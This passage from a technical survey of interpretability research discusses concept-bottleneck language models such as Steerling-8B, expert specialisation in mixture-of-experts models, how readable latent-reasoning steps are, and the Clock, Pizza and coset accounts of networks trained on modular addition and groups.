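h = k̂ + û + ε.

The first part, k̂, is the sum of the named concepts' learned directions, each multiplied by that concept's score between 0 and 1. The second part, û, is the same kind of sum over 101,196 unnamed concepts, whose meanings nobody chose. The third part, ε, is whatever is left of h.

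Since a token's score is the product of h and that token's output vector W, it splits in the same way:

score = k̂·W + û·W + ε·W.

Suppose a model has only two dimensions, h is (3, 1), and the output vector for the word "trial" is (2, 1). The score for "trial" is then 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7.

| Part of h | Vector | Contribution to "trial" |
|---|---|---|
| "Court proceedings": score 0.9, direction (2, 0) | (1.8, 0) | 3.6 |
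| "Tennis": score 0.1, direction (0, −2) | (0, −0.2) | −0.2 |
| An unnamed concept: score 0.5, direction (2, 2) | (1, 1) | 3.0 |
| Remainder | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.6 |
| Total | (3, 1) | 7.0 |

The split is exact because the remainder is whatever the other parts leave over, so the numbers would add up even if the concept directions were random. The split is informative only if the concepts match their names and the remainder is small.

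Three extra losses are meant to ensure this. The *concept loss* compares the model's concept scores with the labels. Labels show which concepts occur in a chunk but not where, so training combines the scores at different tokens into the probability that the concept occurs at least once:

1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…

If a concept scores 0.5 at each of three tokens, its combined score is 0.875. A concept that the labelling model overlooks counts as absent, so Steerling also learns the labelling model's mistakes.

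The *reconstruction loss* trains the unnamed concepts to capture what is left of h after subtracting the labelled concepts, which shrinks the remainder. The *independence loss* penalises correlations between the named and unnamed parts, to discourage storing the same information in both. Training also randomly drops the remainder, so that the model can't rely on it too heavily.

### Whether the cost grows with scale

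To measure how much the concept module reduces performance, Madsen and colleagues trained next-token models and diffusion models, each with and without the module. The transformers had between 10 million and 5 billion parameters. For each of these four families, they varied model size to estimate the lowest loss reachable at several compute budgets. They then fitted a power law, in which loss is proportional to compute raised to an exponent. A more negative exponent means that loss falls faster as compute increases.

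| Type of model | Exponent without concepts | Exponent with concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token | −0.060 | −0.070 |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | −0.072 |

Madsen and colleagues describe the gap in loss as a small, fixed offset. Strictly, because the exponents differ, the gap changes with compute, in favour of the concept models. This is probably because the list of concepts stays the same size as the transformer grows. The concept module's share of the parameters falls from about 89% in the smallest model to 4% in Steerling-8B. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), an earlier account of the project, also found nearly parallel curves for models with and without concepts.

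This comparison shows no sign of a penalty that grows with compute. The study refers to three orders of magnitude of compute, but the budgets compared here range only from 6 × 10¹⁸ to about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of roughly 50. Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much compute as the largest of these budgets, and there is no matching model without concepts to compare it with.

A second kind of fit, which includes a minimum possible loss (the floor), predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72. This suggests that concept models scale fairly predictably, but it doesn't show how well an ordinary model would have done with the same training. The fitted floors also look unreliable, and their uncertainty ranges overlap. For next-token models, the floor is 1.86 without concepts and 1.19 with them, which would mean that very large models predict text much better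 with a concept module.

### Whether larger models are easier to understand

The scaling study uses four measures of interpretability. The last two columns show Steerling-8B before and after it learned to follow instructions.

| Measure | Definition | Better | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Error in detecting labelled concepts in new text | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | Correlation between the named and unnamed parts | Lower | 1.55 | 2.86 |
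| Concept contribution | Share of a token's score from named and unnamed concepts together, ignoring signs | Higher | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Concept alignment | A language model's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the tokens a concept favours match its name | Higher | 3.77 | 3.81 |

All four improved with compute, in both next-token and diffusion models. Madsen and colleagues conclude that models become easier to understand as they grow. But training directly rewards the first three, so they should improve with more training and larger models. The improvement in the fourth is more interesting because no loss in the scaling runs connects a concept's name to particular tokens.

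The concept loss is hard to interpret without a baseline, because it averages over all 33,732 concepts and nearly all of them are absent from any given chunk. If a chunk has eight labels, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability, 8 in 33,732, would have a loss of about 0.0022. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), gives better evidence that Steerling detects concepts. It reports an AUC of 96.2% on new text. AUC is the chance that an example with a concept scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 50%. When Ismail and colleagues used AUC to compare model sizes in 2025, however, concept detection was about the same at every size, though their design was slightly different and had no remainder.

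The measures also did not improve steadily while Steerling-8B was training. The independence loss rose sharply in the last third of the main training run. Changes to the training brought it down again, but it almost doubled when the model learned to follow instructions. Two fits to the small models also gave very different predictions for this loss. The fit based on compute alone predicted 2.16. The other, which treated model size and training data separately and described the small diffusion models better, predicted 0.62. The actual loss was 1.55, which is better than the first prediction but worse than the second.

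### Performance at 8 billion parameters

Before instruction training, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Six open models of similar size, released between 2023 and 2025, averaged 57.8%. Madsen and colleagues describe Steerling's performance as within about 10% of that of models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. Steerling beat two of the six, LLaMA2 7B and DeepSeek 7B, but scored well below the best, OLMo 2 7B, which averaged 67.3%.

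The gap was wider after instruction training. Steerling averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, about a quarter lower than the 45.4% average of the five models it was compared with. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the concepts, because the models also differ in training data and methods. But both show that a concept-based model of this size can be useful.

### What the split leaves unexplained

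The split covers only the last step of the computation. In the invented example, it shows that "court proceedings" added 3.6 to the score for "trial", but not how the model recognised that the text was about a court. That happened earlier, in the transformer, which contains about 96% of the parameters and is as hard to interpret as any other transformer. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim to make the whole model understandable. A weight-sparse circuit shows more of how a model carries out a task step by step.

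Even in the last step, a concept's score may carry information that its name doesn't describe, which researchers call *leakage*. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. The calculation of its contribution would still be correct, but a reader would misunderstand what had influenced the output. To discourage leakage, training often replaces the model's own concept scores with the labels, especially early on. The replacements stop before training ends because a user's text has no labels.

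The unnamed concepts can also contain information about a named one even when the independence loss is low, because the loss detects only linear relations. For example, if a named quantity x is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, an unnamed concept equal to x² has zero correlation with x, although x completely determines it.

A more basic problem is that much of a prediction may come from unnamed concepts. In the invented example, concept contribution is 6.4/7, or 91%, but the named concepts supply less than half of the score. Steerling's 87.6% also combines named and unnamed concepts. Guide Labs reports that removing the remainder from the trained model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is evidence that the remainder matters little, but it doesn't show how much the named and unnamed concepts each contribute.

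Three quarters of Steerling-8B's concepts are unnamed, but some of these turn out to be understandable. According to Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026), the model learned concepts for British spelling, typing errors and the word "you" in six languages. People had to work out these meanings after training, as they do with the directions that sparse autoencoders find.

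### Comparing designs on a small scale

Barbiero and colleagues compared four ways of handling what the names leave out. Their test is only partly independent, because one of the four is their own design and Madsen and colleagues thank Barbiero for feedback on the Steerling paper. All the models learned from the same children's stories:

- a pure bottleneck, which uses named concepts alone;
- a bottleneck with an unrestricted second channel;
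- a small imitation of Steerling;
- a bottleneck with an *isolated* second channel. The named part learns to predict tokens by itself, and the second channel learns to correct its predictions without being able to change it.

All four designs detected concepts accurately, and a second channel without named concepts closed most of the perplexity gap with an ordinary model. The isolated design came closest, but when its second channel was switched off, its perplexity was about as bad as the pure bottleneck's. The named concepts had kept their role, but most of the fluency came from the second channel. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that such models match ordinary ones without any compromise on interpretability.

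The second channel also weakened the concepts' influence on predictions. When Barbiero and colleagues changed concept scores in the model with an unrestricted channel, its predictions changed only about a third as much as the pure bottleneck's. Concepts had about twice as much influence in the isolated design as in the unrestricted one. The imitation of Steerling showed the weakest effect, but the comparison isn't fair because the experiment altered its early layers instead of its concept scores. In another test, suppressing a group of concepts in the Steerling imitation almost eliminated the related words.

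They also examined Steerling-8B, measuring how its output vector responds to small changes in the input. About 500 named concepts accounted for nearly all of this response. That is 1.5% of the library, but too many for a person to inspect. Restricting the model to 16 concepts made its predictions worse. The calculation left out the unnamed concepts, so it doesn't measure how much of the complete model's behaviour depends on named ones.

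### Steering with concepts

If Steerling uses a concept's direction to make predictions, adding more of that direction should make the model write about the concept. Madsen and colleagues tested this near the end of the main training run by adding concept directions to the transformer's layers. A language model rated the text from 0 to 2 for how strongly the concept was present and for quality. Steering scored 1.07 for the concept and 0.97 for quality. Describing the concept in the prompt scored 0.91 for the concept and 1.59 for quality, which was better overall. About a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers added their directions.

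The transformer's original training had not included such additions, so Madsen and colleagues trained it to respond to them, using about 400 million tokens, each labelled with its own concepts. Together with other changes to the training, this raised the scores to 1.25 and 1.06. The combined score rose to 1.15, about the same as prompting had achieved before the extra training. Knowing exactly how concepts add up in the last step was therefore not enough by itself to give good control over what the model wrote.

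The fixed library might still help researchers apply findings from one model to another. Madsen and colleagues argue that a shared list of concepts lets researchers explain the outputs of every training run in the same terms. The concept names match by design, but two models could still give the same text different scores for a concept or compute those scores by different mechanisms.

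## Comparisons of existing models: mixtures of experts and hidden-state reasoning

Researchers built most of the designs described so far to make networks easier to understand. Companies usually choose an architecture because it is cheap or fast to run, but two of these choices could also affect how easy a model is to understand. A mixture of experts (MoE) uses only part of the network for each token, which might make the parts easier to interpret. A model that reasons in hidden vectors does not write out its intermediate steps, which might make it harder to follow.

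### How a mixture of experts routes a token

In an MoE, each layer has many separate MLP blocks, called experts, instead of a single one. OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has 64 experts in each of its 16 layers and uses eight of them for any one token. A small matrix called the router chooses the eight. It has one row of weights per expert, and multiplying these rows by the token's vector x gives each expert a score. A softmax turns the scores into weights, and the layer runs only the k experts with the largest ones:

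output = the sum, over the k chosen experts, of gᵢ · Eᵢ(x),

where gᵢ is the weight of expert i and Eᵢ(x) is its output. If three experts have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With k = 2, the layer doesn't run the third expert at all.

A mixture of experts lets a model have many more parameters without much more computation per token. OLMoE has about 7 billion parameters but uses only about 1.3 billion of them for each token. Training usually includes a penalty for using the experts unevenly, because otherwise the router tends to send nearly all tokens to a few of them.

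### Why routing might reduce superposition

A dense network computes every neuron for every token, although most features are absent from most tokens. Because of this sparsity, rare features can share neurons, as they do in superposition. Routing also uses this sparsity, but it skips neurons that the token probably doesn't need, which reduces the benefit of sharing them.

In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) tested this idea on the toy model of superposition, which compresses a list of features and then reconstructs it. They gave the network a router and several experts, each with its own compression matrix, so two features can interfere only if the same expert stores both.

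In one comparison, each network had 100 features and 20 hidden dimensions. One network was dense, and the others divided the dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The dense network stored the most features per dimension, and this number fell towards one as the number of experts increased.

The dense network had a lower loss than the MoEs at every level of feature sparsity, although the gap narrowed with more experts and the paper describes the losses as comparable. This is unsurprising, since the dense network used all 20 dimensions for each input and the MoEs used only four or five. If an active feature is stored only in an expert that the router doesn't choose, the MoE can't reconstruct it. So routing reduced superposition here but worsened performance.

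The paper also uses "monosemantic" in an unusual sense, for features whose directions don't overlap, whether or not they line up with neurons. By this definition, a monosemantic expert could still have polysemantic neurons.

In principle, enough experts could eliminate superposition. Chaudhari and colleagues describe a network with a separate expert for every set of features that can occur together. Each expert gives every feature in its set its own dimension. But if up to five of 100 features can be active at once, this design requires about 75 million experts.

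### Probing for single-neuron concepts

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, looked for the same effect in real language models. They used *k-sparse probing*, which measures how well the best k neurons detect a concept:

1. Collect tokens with and without the concept, such as tokens inside and outside LaTeX subscripts.
2. Calculate how much each neuron's average activation differs between the two groups.
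3. Train a linear classifier on the k neurons with the largest differences, using three quarters of the tokens.
4. Test it on the remaining quarter.

The F1 score combines the share of the classifier's positive answers that are correct with the share of real examples it finds. A perfect score is 1. If one neuron does almost as well as 64, the concept nearly has its own neuron. If the score is low at k = 1 and rises with k, the concept is spread over several neurons.

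Herbst and colleagues tested six dense models and six MoEs on 58 concepts, including parts of speech, elements of LaTeX and code, and simple properties such as capital letters. For each concept, they tried every layer, plus every expert in the MoEs, and kept the best result. Where possible, they compared models that use similar numbers of parameters per token.

The MoEs did better, especially at k = 1, where their scores were often nearly perfect. Models that used a smaller fraction of their experts also tended to score higher. Mixtral-8x7B, which uses two of eight experts, did noticeably worse than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses eight of 128.

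To check whether size could explain the results, Herbst and colleagues compared OLMoE with OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same laboratory with a similar total number of parameters. OLMoE did significantly better, although OLMo-7B uses several times as many parameters for each token. They consider this strong evidence that sparse routing is the main cause.

### Other differences between the models

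However, the two models differ in more than their routing. *Deconstructing Pre-training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) documents several differences between them. The neuron totals below follow from the layer sizes.

| | OLMoE-1B-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 16 | 32 |
| MLP neurons in the whole model | 1.05 million | 0.35 million |
| Training text | about 5.0 trillion tokens | about 2.5 trillion tokens |
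| Type of text | more code and mathematics | mainly general web text |

More than half of the 58 concepts concern code or LaTeX, so OLMoE's training text could have given it better neurons for them regardless of the router. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because MoEs were also ahead on parts of speech and ordinary text. But OLMoE also has three times as many neurons, so there are more chances for one to match a concept.

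Wang and colleagues found a large difference between OLMoE and OLMo-7B even in the attention heads, which the router doesn't control. Switching off the ten most important heads reduced performance on a test of factual and linguistic relations by less than 10% in OLMoE and by about half in OLMo-7B. The router may affect the heads indirectly, but the difference could also come from the training text or the number of layers.

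The probing procedure also favoured MoEs. Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it. This is partly fair, because the router keeps other tokens away from those neurons, but it can change the proportion of examples that contain the concept. If 90% of the tokens that reach an expert have the concept, a classifier that always answers "yes" gets an F1 score of 0.95, compared with 0.67 on a balanced set.

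The comparison also takes the best score from 1,024 experts in OLMoE but only 32 layers in OLMo-7B. On average, each expert receives only about 625 of the 5,000 tokens for a concept, and a quarter of those are used for testing. With more candidates and fewer tokens behind each score, OLMoE's best score is more likely to be partly luck.

Like other correlational measures, probing also can't show whether the model uses what a neuron detects.

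Training both designs on the same text removes some of these problems. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) did this with two five-layer models that used the same number of parameters per token. They then trained a *crosscoder*, a kind of sparse autoencoder that describes both models' activations with one list of features but can give each feature a different direction in each model. They classified 18,940 features as shared, 3,226 as specific to the dense model and 910 as specific to the MoE.

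They conclude that the MoE learned fewer and more specialised features. But the features specific to the MoE fired more often than the shared ones, which hardly suggests specialisation, and the researchers did not examine what any of the features meant. Many supposedly shared features had unrelated directions in the two models. These features could still match, because separately trained models needn't use the same axes. Even so, the crosscoder's counts are weak evidence about which design is easier to understand.

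### Whether a whole expert has one job

If most of an expert's neurons have one meaning and the router sends it related tokens, people may be able to describe the expert as a whole, which would leave far fewer parts to explain. Herbst and colleagues automatically labelled hundreds of experts in three models. For each expert, they collected 40 passages in which it added an especially large vector to the residual stream. Gemini 3 Flash wrote a one-sentence label based on 20 of them, then used the label to distinguish ten of the remaining passages from ten in which other experts were active. Most labels had F1 scores above 0.8.

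Many labels described something narrower than a subject such as biology. For example, one expert closed brackets in LaTeX, and another completed the rules of role-playing games. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialise in fine-grained tasks.

They also tested 30 OLMoE experts on new sentences written to match their labels. In most cases, the expert was among the eight in its layer that did most to raise the score of the expected word. But OLMoE runs only eight experts per layer for each token, so an expert can reach the top eight just because the router selected it. The test is better evidence that the labels predict routing, because the router consistently selected the experts for matching sentences but left them out in 80% of cases when the sentences were written for other experts.

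Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) argue in *RouterInterp* that a typical expert has many unrelated jobs. Their argument is also based on interference. Features that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering with each other, so routing works better when each expert gets a mixture of topics.

To test this, they used sparse autoencoders to find the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose a given expert. They then sorted the features by meaning into about 50 groups. If each expert specialized in a single subject, its features should all fall into one group. On average, they fell into 10.8 groups in OLMoE and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Random features would fall into about 16.6. Expecting only one group is strict, since a subject as broad as medicine could cover several, but some experts combined clearly unrelated subjects. For example,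 one responded to instructions for C++ compilers and to herbs and spices.

Lasy and colleagues also repeated Herbst and colleagues' labelling method, but tested the labels on a wider range of text instead of only the passages where an expert had its largest effect. The F1 scores were 0.305 for OLMoE and 0.383 for gpt-oss-20b. These aren't directly comparable with the original 0.8, because only 15% of the new test passages were positive examples, so always answering "yes" would score 0.26 instead of 0.67. The labels still did only moderately better than always answering "yes". Labels based on sparse autoencoder features scored 0.60 and 0.49.

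The high scores in the original study therefore seem to depend partly on testing the strongest examples, a problem that also affects ratings of single neurons. This doesn't contradict the probing results, because each OLMoE expert has 1,024 neurons, which could include clean detectors for many unrelated concepts. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) likewise cites earlier findings that experts often have several meanings and that routing matches human topics only weakly. According to Lasy and colleagues, routing becomes easier to interpret with many more experts, but using that many is inefficient.

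Routing also depends on more than the topic. The router is a single matrix, so tokens with similar vectors get similar scores. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) therefore argue in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* that explaining an expert's specialisation is at least as hard as explaining the vectors. They ran many models' solutions to 30 competition maths problems through three MoEs. Two models' solutions to the same problem shared only about 60% of their most-used experts, about the same overlap as between one model's solutions to different problems.

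They also found that an exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon activated nearly identical experts in the later layers of gpt-oss-20b. The pattern for the exam question changed only as the model wrote its answer. An expert's label based on text the model reads may therefore not describe what that expert does when the model writes.

### Reasoning without written steps

Many language models solve difficult problems by writing out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. At each position, the model turns its final vector into a token and then reads that token as its next input. The text doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer, but people can check it for mistakes or signs of cheating.

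In *latent reasoning*, the model feeds the final vector back as the next input without choosing a token. This is faster, because one vector can replace a written step of several tokens. The vector may also carry more information than a token. One token from a vocabulary of 50,000 conveys at most about 16 bits, whereas the final vector of GPT-2 Small has 768 numbers.

A *looped transformer* also reasons in vectors. It runs the same layers several times before answering, which adds computation without adding weights. In either design, the intermediate vectors need not correspond to anything a person would write.

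### What researchers could read in the hidden steps

In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) studied two methods of latent reasoning, Coconut and CODI, each applied to GPT-2 Small and to a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Both methods train the model on written solutions. Coconut gradually replaces the written steps with vectors during training. CODI trains written and hidden reasoning together and aligns their vectors at one important token. All four models used six hidden steps.

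Dilgren and Wiegreffe first tested whether the models needed these steps by making them answer early. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer without any hidden steps. Models that reasoned in words needed between 47% and 98% of their steps. Coconut can evidently answer such puzzles without its hidden steps, although earlier researchers had suggested that it solves them by exploring many paths at once in its hidden vectors.

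On arithmetic word problems, the models did need some of their hidden steps, but the benefit was modest. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also trained models that could either answer directly or use hidden steps. Hidden steps improved arithmetic accuracy by at most 5.9 percentage points, and direct answers were slightly more accurate in two of four cases.

To read a hidden step in the arithmetic problems, they passed the vector through the model's output layer, as if to choose a token, and listed the ten highest-scoring tokens. In one problem, a woman solves three crosswords in 10 minutes each and eight sudokus in 5 minutes each. The written solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. During the model's reasoning, the top-scoring token was 30, then 40, then 70, with other tokens in between.

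A program then searched these lists for a complete correct solution. It found one for 65–93% of the problems the models answered correctly, depending on the model, and for 24–36% of those they got wrong. As a baseline, it searched for five solutions to unrelated problems and found at least one in 2–8% of cases.

The search could use numbers from the question as well as those in the hidden steps. Without the question's numbers, its success rate on correctly answered problems fell to 8–17% for three of the four models. Their hidden steps mostly showed the results of calculations rather than their inputs. Signs such as + and × rarely appeared in any model.

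A second method, which doesn't require a known solution, is to guess which calculation produced a number and then change the question to test the guess. If a hidden step represents 10 × 3 = 30, changing three crosswords to four should turn the 30 into a 40. Dilgren and Wiegreffe tried three such changes for each step. For the GPT-2 version of Coconut, they found a full solution for 93% of correct answers when they required one successful test per step, and for 67% when they required all three.

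The method worked much worse on wrong answers, with success rates up to 62 percentage points lower, which limits its use for explaining a model's mistakes. It also found far fewer solutions in the Llama version of Coconut than in the GPT-2 version, although the two versions of CODI differed little.

These tests show that the hidden vectors change with the question, but not that the answer depends on them. Showing that would require changing a vector directly and checking whether the answer changes to match. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also warn that the hidden steps may be readable only because both methods train on written solutions.

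### Hidden steps trained to match written ones

An experiment by Fan, Svete and Lee (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, supports this warning. Their model, LOTUS, has 150 extra positions between the question and the answer, divided into six blocks of 25. Each block corresponds to one step of a written solution. The model updates all the positions together:

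h(t) = f(E + h(t−1)),

where f is the model's full stack of layers, E contains the learned starting vectors for the extra positions, and h(t) contains their vectors after loop t. After six loops, the model uses the resulting vectors to write its answer. Training rewards correct answers, but it also rewards each extra position for predicting the corresponding token of the written solution.

Fan and colleagues applied LOTUS, a method for hidden-state reasoning, to a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The resulting model solved 70.0% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, compared with 71.5% for a model that wrote out its steps. Its reasoning took 133 milliseconds per problem, compared with 339 for the model that wrote out its steps.

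Reading the final vectors through the output layer gave a top token that matched the written solution 70.9% of the time. This includes symbols such as equals signs, which are probably easy to predict. When the model was trained on answers alone, the match fell to 9.4%, but it still solved 63.3% of the problems, compared with 38.3% for a model that answered without any reasoning. Looping therefore improved performance without making the steps readable by this method, although another method might still decode them.

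Training on the written steps alone gave a match of only 9.1%, which is puzzling because the training directly rewards what the test measures. Fan and colleagues think the reward for correct answers is needed to make the separate positions work together.

The vectors also contained traces of other valid solutions. Fan and colleagues looked for numbers that appear in a different correct solution but not in the standard one. In 64% of cases, the number was among the top five tokens at one or more of the 150 positions. These numbers were much more probable than random ones, but much less probable than those in the standard solution. LOTUS may therefore represent several ways of solving a problem at once.

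LOTUS writes its answer directly from the vectors, never from the decoded steps. The vectors could contain information that the output layer doesn't reveal.

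## Small networks understood completely: modular addition and groups

Nobody has a complete description of what a language model computes, so researchers can't be sure that they have found everything in its hidden vectors. Some therefore train tiny networks on exact mathematical tasks. For example, a network that adds two numbers from 0 to 58 has only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible inputs, so researchers can test a proposed explanation of how it works on all of them. Several teams have still disagreed about whether nearly identical networks use the same algorithm, even though it should be possible to check.

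### Adding angles: the Clock

Modular addition keeps only the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number, the modulus. With a modulus of 12, 8 + 6 gives 2, just as six hours after 8 o'clock is 2 o'clock.

Nanda and colleagues found that a small transformer trained on such sums places the numbers on a circle. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call its method the Clock algorithm. With a modulus of 12, it works as follows:

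1. Give each number an angle, in steps of 30 degrees. The number 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180.
2. Add the angles. The total is 420 degrees, which is the same direction as 60.
3. Find the number at that angle. The number at 60 degrees is 2.

The network stores each angle as a pair of coordinates, its cosine and sine. For angles a and b, the sum's first coordinate is

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b,

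and the formula for the sine is similar. The network therefore has to multiply numbers from one input by numbers from the other. Attention can do this, because a head calculates its attention weights from the tokens and then multiplies them by the vectors it copies. Finally, the network gives each candidate answer, at angle c, the score cos(a + b − c), which is highest for the correct sum.

### Averaging points: the Pizza

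Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with constant attention, which can add the two points but not multiply their coordinates. These networks still learned the task perfectly, by what Zhong and colleagues call the Pizza algorithm. It takes the average of the two points:

average = cos((a − b)/2) · (cos((a + b)/2), sin((a + b)/2)).

The average is at half the summed angle, or directly opposite, and its length is |cos((a − b)/2)|. For 8 + 6, the summed angle is 420 degrees, and the average is at half that, 210 degrees, with a length of cos 30°, or about 0.87.

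The direction alone doesn't give the answer, because 1 + 1 is also 2 but its average is at 30 degrees, directly opposite 210. All pairs with the same sum have averages on one line through the centre, so each answer corresponds to two opposite slices of the pizza. The network therefore has to treat opposite directions alike, which it can do with absolute values. The difference |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, so it roughly doubles the angle. Two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

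For 8 + 6, the average has coordinates (−0.75, −0.43). The difference between their absolute values is 0.32, and the same calculation on axes turned by 45 degrees gives 0.61. The point (0.32, 0.61) is at about 63 degrees, and the nearest number is 2, at 60 degrees. The trained networks use a more complicated version of this calculation, but their scores closely follow the formula

score for c = |cos((a − b)/2)| · cos(a + b − c).

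The Pizza has trouble when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle, because its score includes the first factor, which the Clock's score lacks. The numbers 1 and 7 are at 30 and 210 degrees, so their average is at the centre of the circle and has no direction. The average of 2 and 8 is also at the centre, so no later step can distinguish the two pairs, even though their sums are 8 and 10.

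Networks get around this by using several circles, each with a different step size, or frequency, between neighbouring numbers. With a modulus of 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but 0 and 29 are 177 degrees apart on the basic circle, and the length of their average is only 0.03. On a circle with steps twice as long, they are about 6 degrees apart and the length is almost 1. The network adds the scores from all its circles, so the second circle compensates for the weak signal from the first.

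Zhong and colleagues tested this by removing circles from a trained Pizza network. With one circle left, it got 32.8% of the sums right and failed completely at certain distances between the two numbers. With three circles it got 91.4% right, and with six it got all of them right.

### Switching algorithms by changing the architecture

To find out what determines the algorithm, Zhong and colleagues mixed the two kinds of attention:

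attention used = α × learned attention + (1 − α) × constant attention.

They trained many networks with α between 0 and 1 and used two measures to identify the algorithms. The first is how similarly the score responds to small changes in either input. It was 0.99 for a typical Pizza network, which treats the inputs symmetrically, and 0.33 for a typical Clock network. The second is how little the correct answer's score depends on the distance between the two inputs. It was 0.17 for the Pizza network and 0.85 for the Clock network.

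As α increased, the networks switched fairly sharply from the Pizza to the Clock. Wider networks switched at a higher α. Zhong and colleagues think this is because extra width makes the ordinary layers more capable but helps attention less, since each attention weight is still a single number.

All these networks solved the same task perfectly, so this is direct evidence that architecture affects the mechanism a network learns. But it covers only networks that place the numbers on circles. Among networks that learned the task, 34% of those with one layer passed the test for circles, compared with 6–12% of those with two to four layers. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left those networks' algorithms for later study. The test was strict, so some networks may have failed it only because they mixed several frequencies.

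### From clock arithmetic to groups

Modular addition is an example of a *group*, a set of operations that one can combine and undo. Another is the set of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects, which mathematicians call S5. A network trained on S5 receives two rearrangements and has to output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other. The order matters, unlike in addition.

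Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks solve all such tasks with a general form of the Clock that uses *irreducible representations*. A representation assigns a matrix to each element of the group so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements. It is irreducible if it can't be split into smaller representations. For clock arithmetic, the matrices are rotations, and each frequency gives a different representation.

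In this account, the network looks up the matrices for the two inputs and multiplies them. For each candidate answer, it then multiplies the result by the inverse of the candidate's matrix and adds up the diagonal entries, a sum called the trace. For the correct answer the two matrices cancel, leaving the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. The trace of a rotation by an angle θ is 2 cos θ, so in modular addition the trace is the Clock's score.

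Chughtai and colleagues tested the idea by training MLPs and transformers on seven groups, with four seeds for each combination. They concluded that every network used the algorithm. In one S5 network, two representations explained 85% of the variation in the output scores. Removing the matrix product for the more important representation raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55.

However, the networks did not all use the same representations. Among 50 networks trained on S5 that differed only in their random seeds, most used two representations but some used more, and which ones they used varied. Transformers consistently used fewer than MLPs, although they had more parameters. Chughtai and colleagues saw this as evidence against strong universality and for weak universality, in which networks share only principles.

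### The same networks explained with cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on S5 and on S6, the rearrangements of six objects. They concluded instead that the networks' circuits were based on cosets.

A *subgroup* is a smaller group inside a group. In addition with modulus 6, the numbers 0 and 3 form a subgroup, because adding them in any combination gives 0 or 3. Combining every member of a subgroup with the same element gives a *coset*. Adding 1 to each member of {0, 3} gives {1, 4}, and adding 2 gives {2, 5}. These two cosets and {0, 3}, which is also a coset, divide the group without overlapping. In S5, the rearrangements that keep the object in position 5 in place form a subgroup. One of its cosets contains all the rearrangements that move this object to position 1, another contains all those that move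 it to position 2, and so on.

Suppose a neuron has to detect whether two rearrangements together move an object from position 5 to position 1. The first rearrangement moves the object to some position, and the second has to move it from there to position 1. In an example from Stander and colleagues, the first rearrangement contributes −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 to the neuron's input if it moves the object to position 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, respectively. The second contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 if the object it moves to position 1 comes from position 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, respectively. The contributions cancel exactly when the two positions match.

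A ReLU neuron fires only if the total is positive, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed to detect negative totals. If either fires, the object doesn't end up in position 1. With five objects and five positions, there are 25 such checks, enough to identify the combined rearrangement by elimination.

The evidence for this account comes from 128 networks trained on S5 and 100 trained on S6. For over 99% of the neurons, knowing which coset an input belonged to helped predict the neuron's response. Removing the other neurons reduced accuracy in only two of the 128 S5 networks. Stander and colleagues also replaced the ReLU with an absolute value, which lets one neuron detect both positive and negative totals. The loss fell without further training, which their account explains and, they argue, the matrix account doesn't. They found no sign of matrix multiplication except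 in the simplest representation, which only distinguishes even rearrangements from odd ones.

The output scores are poor evidence for choosing between the coset account and the matrix account. Suppose a network scores each candidate rearrangement by counting the objects that the candidate and the correct answer put in the same position. This count equals both the number of these cosets they share and the number of objects left in place after applying the correct rearrangement and then undoing the candidate. The number left in place is the trace of the matrix for the combined rearrangement, so both accounts predict the same scores.

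### Half of the networks explained

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, by Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), reconciles much of this. In every S5 network they examined, each neuron used a single representation and had inputs that depended on cosets, the two properties reported earlier. Wu and colleagues argue that each earlier team correctly described individual neurons but not how the neurons work together.

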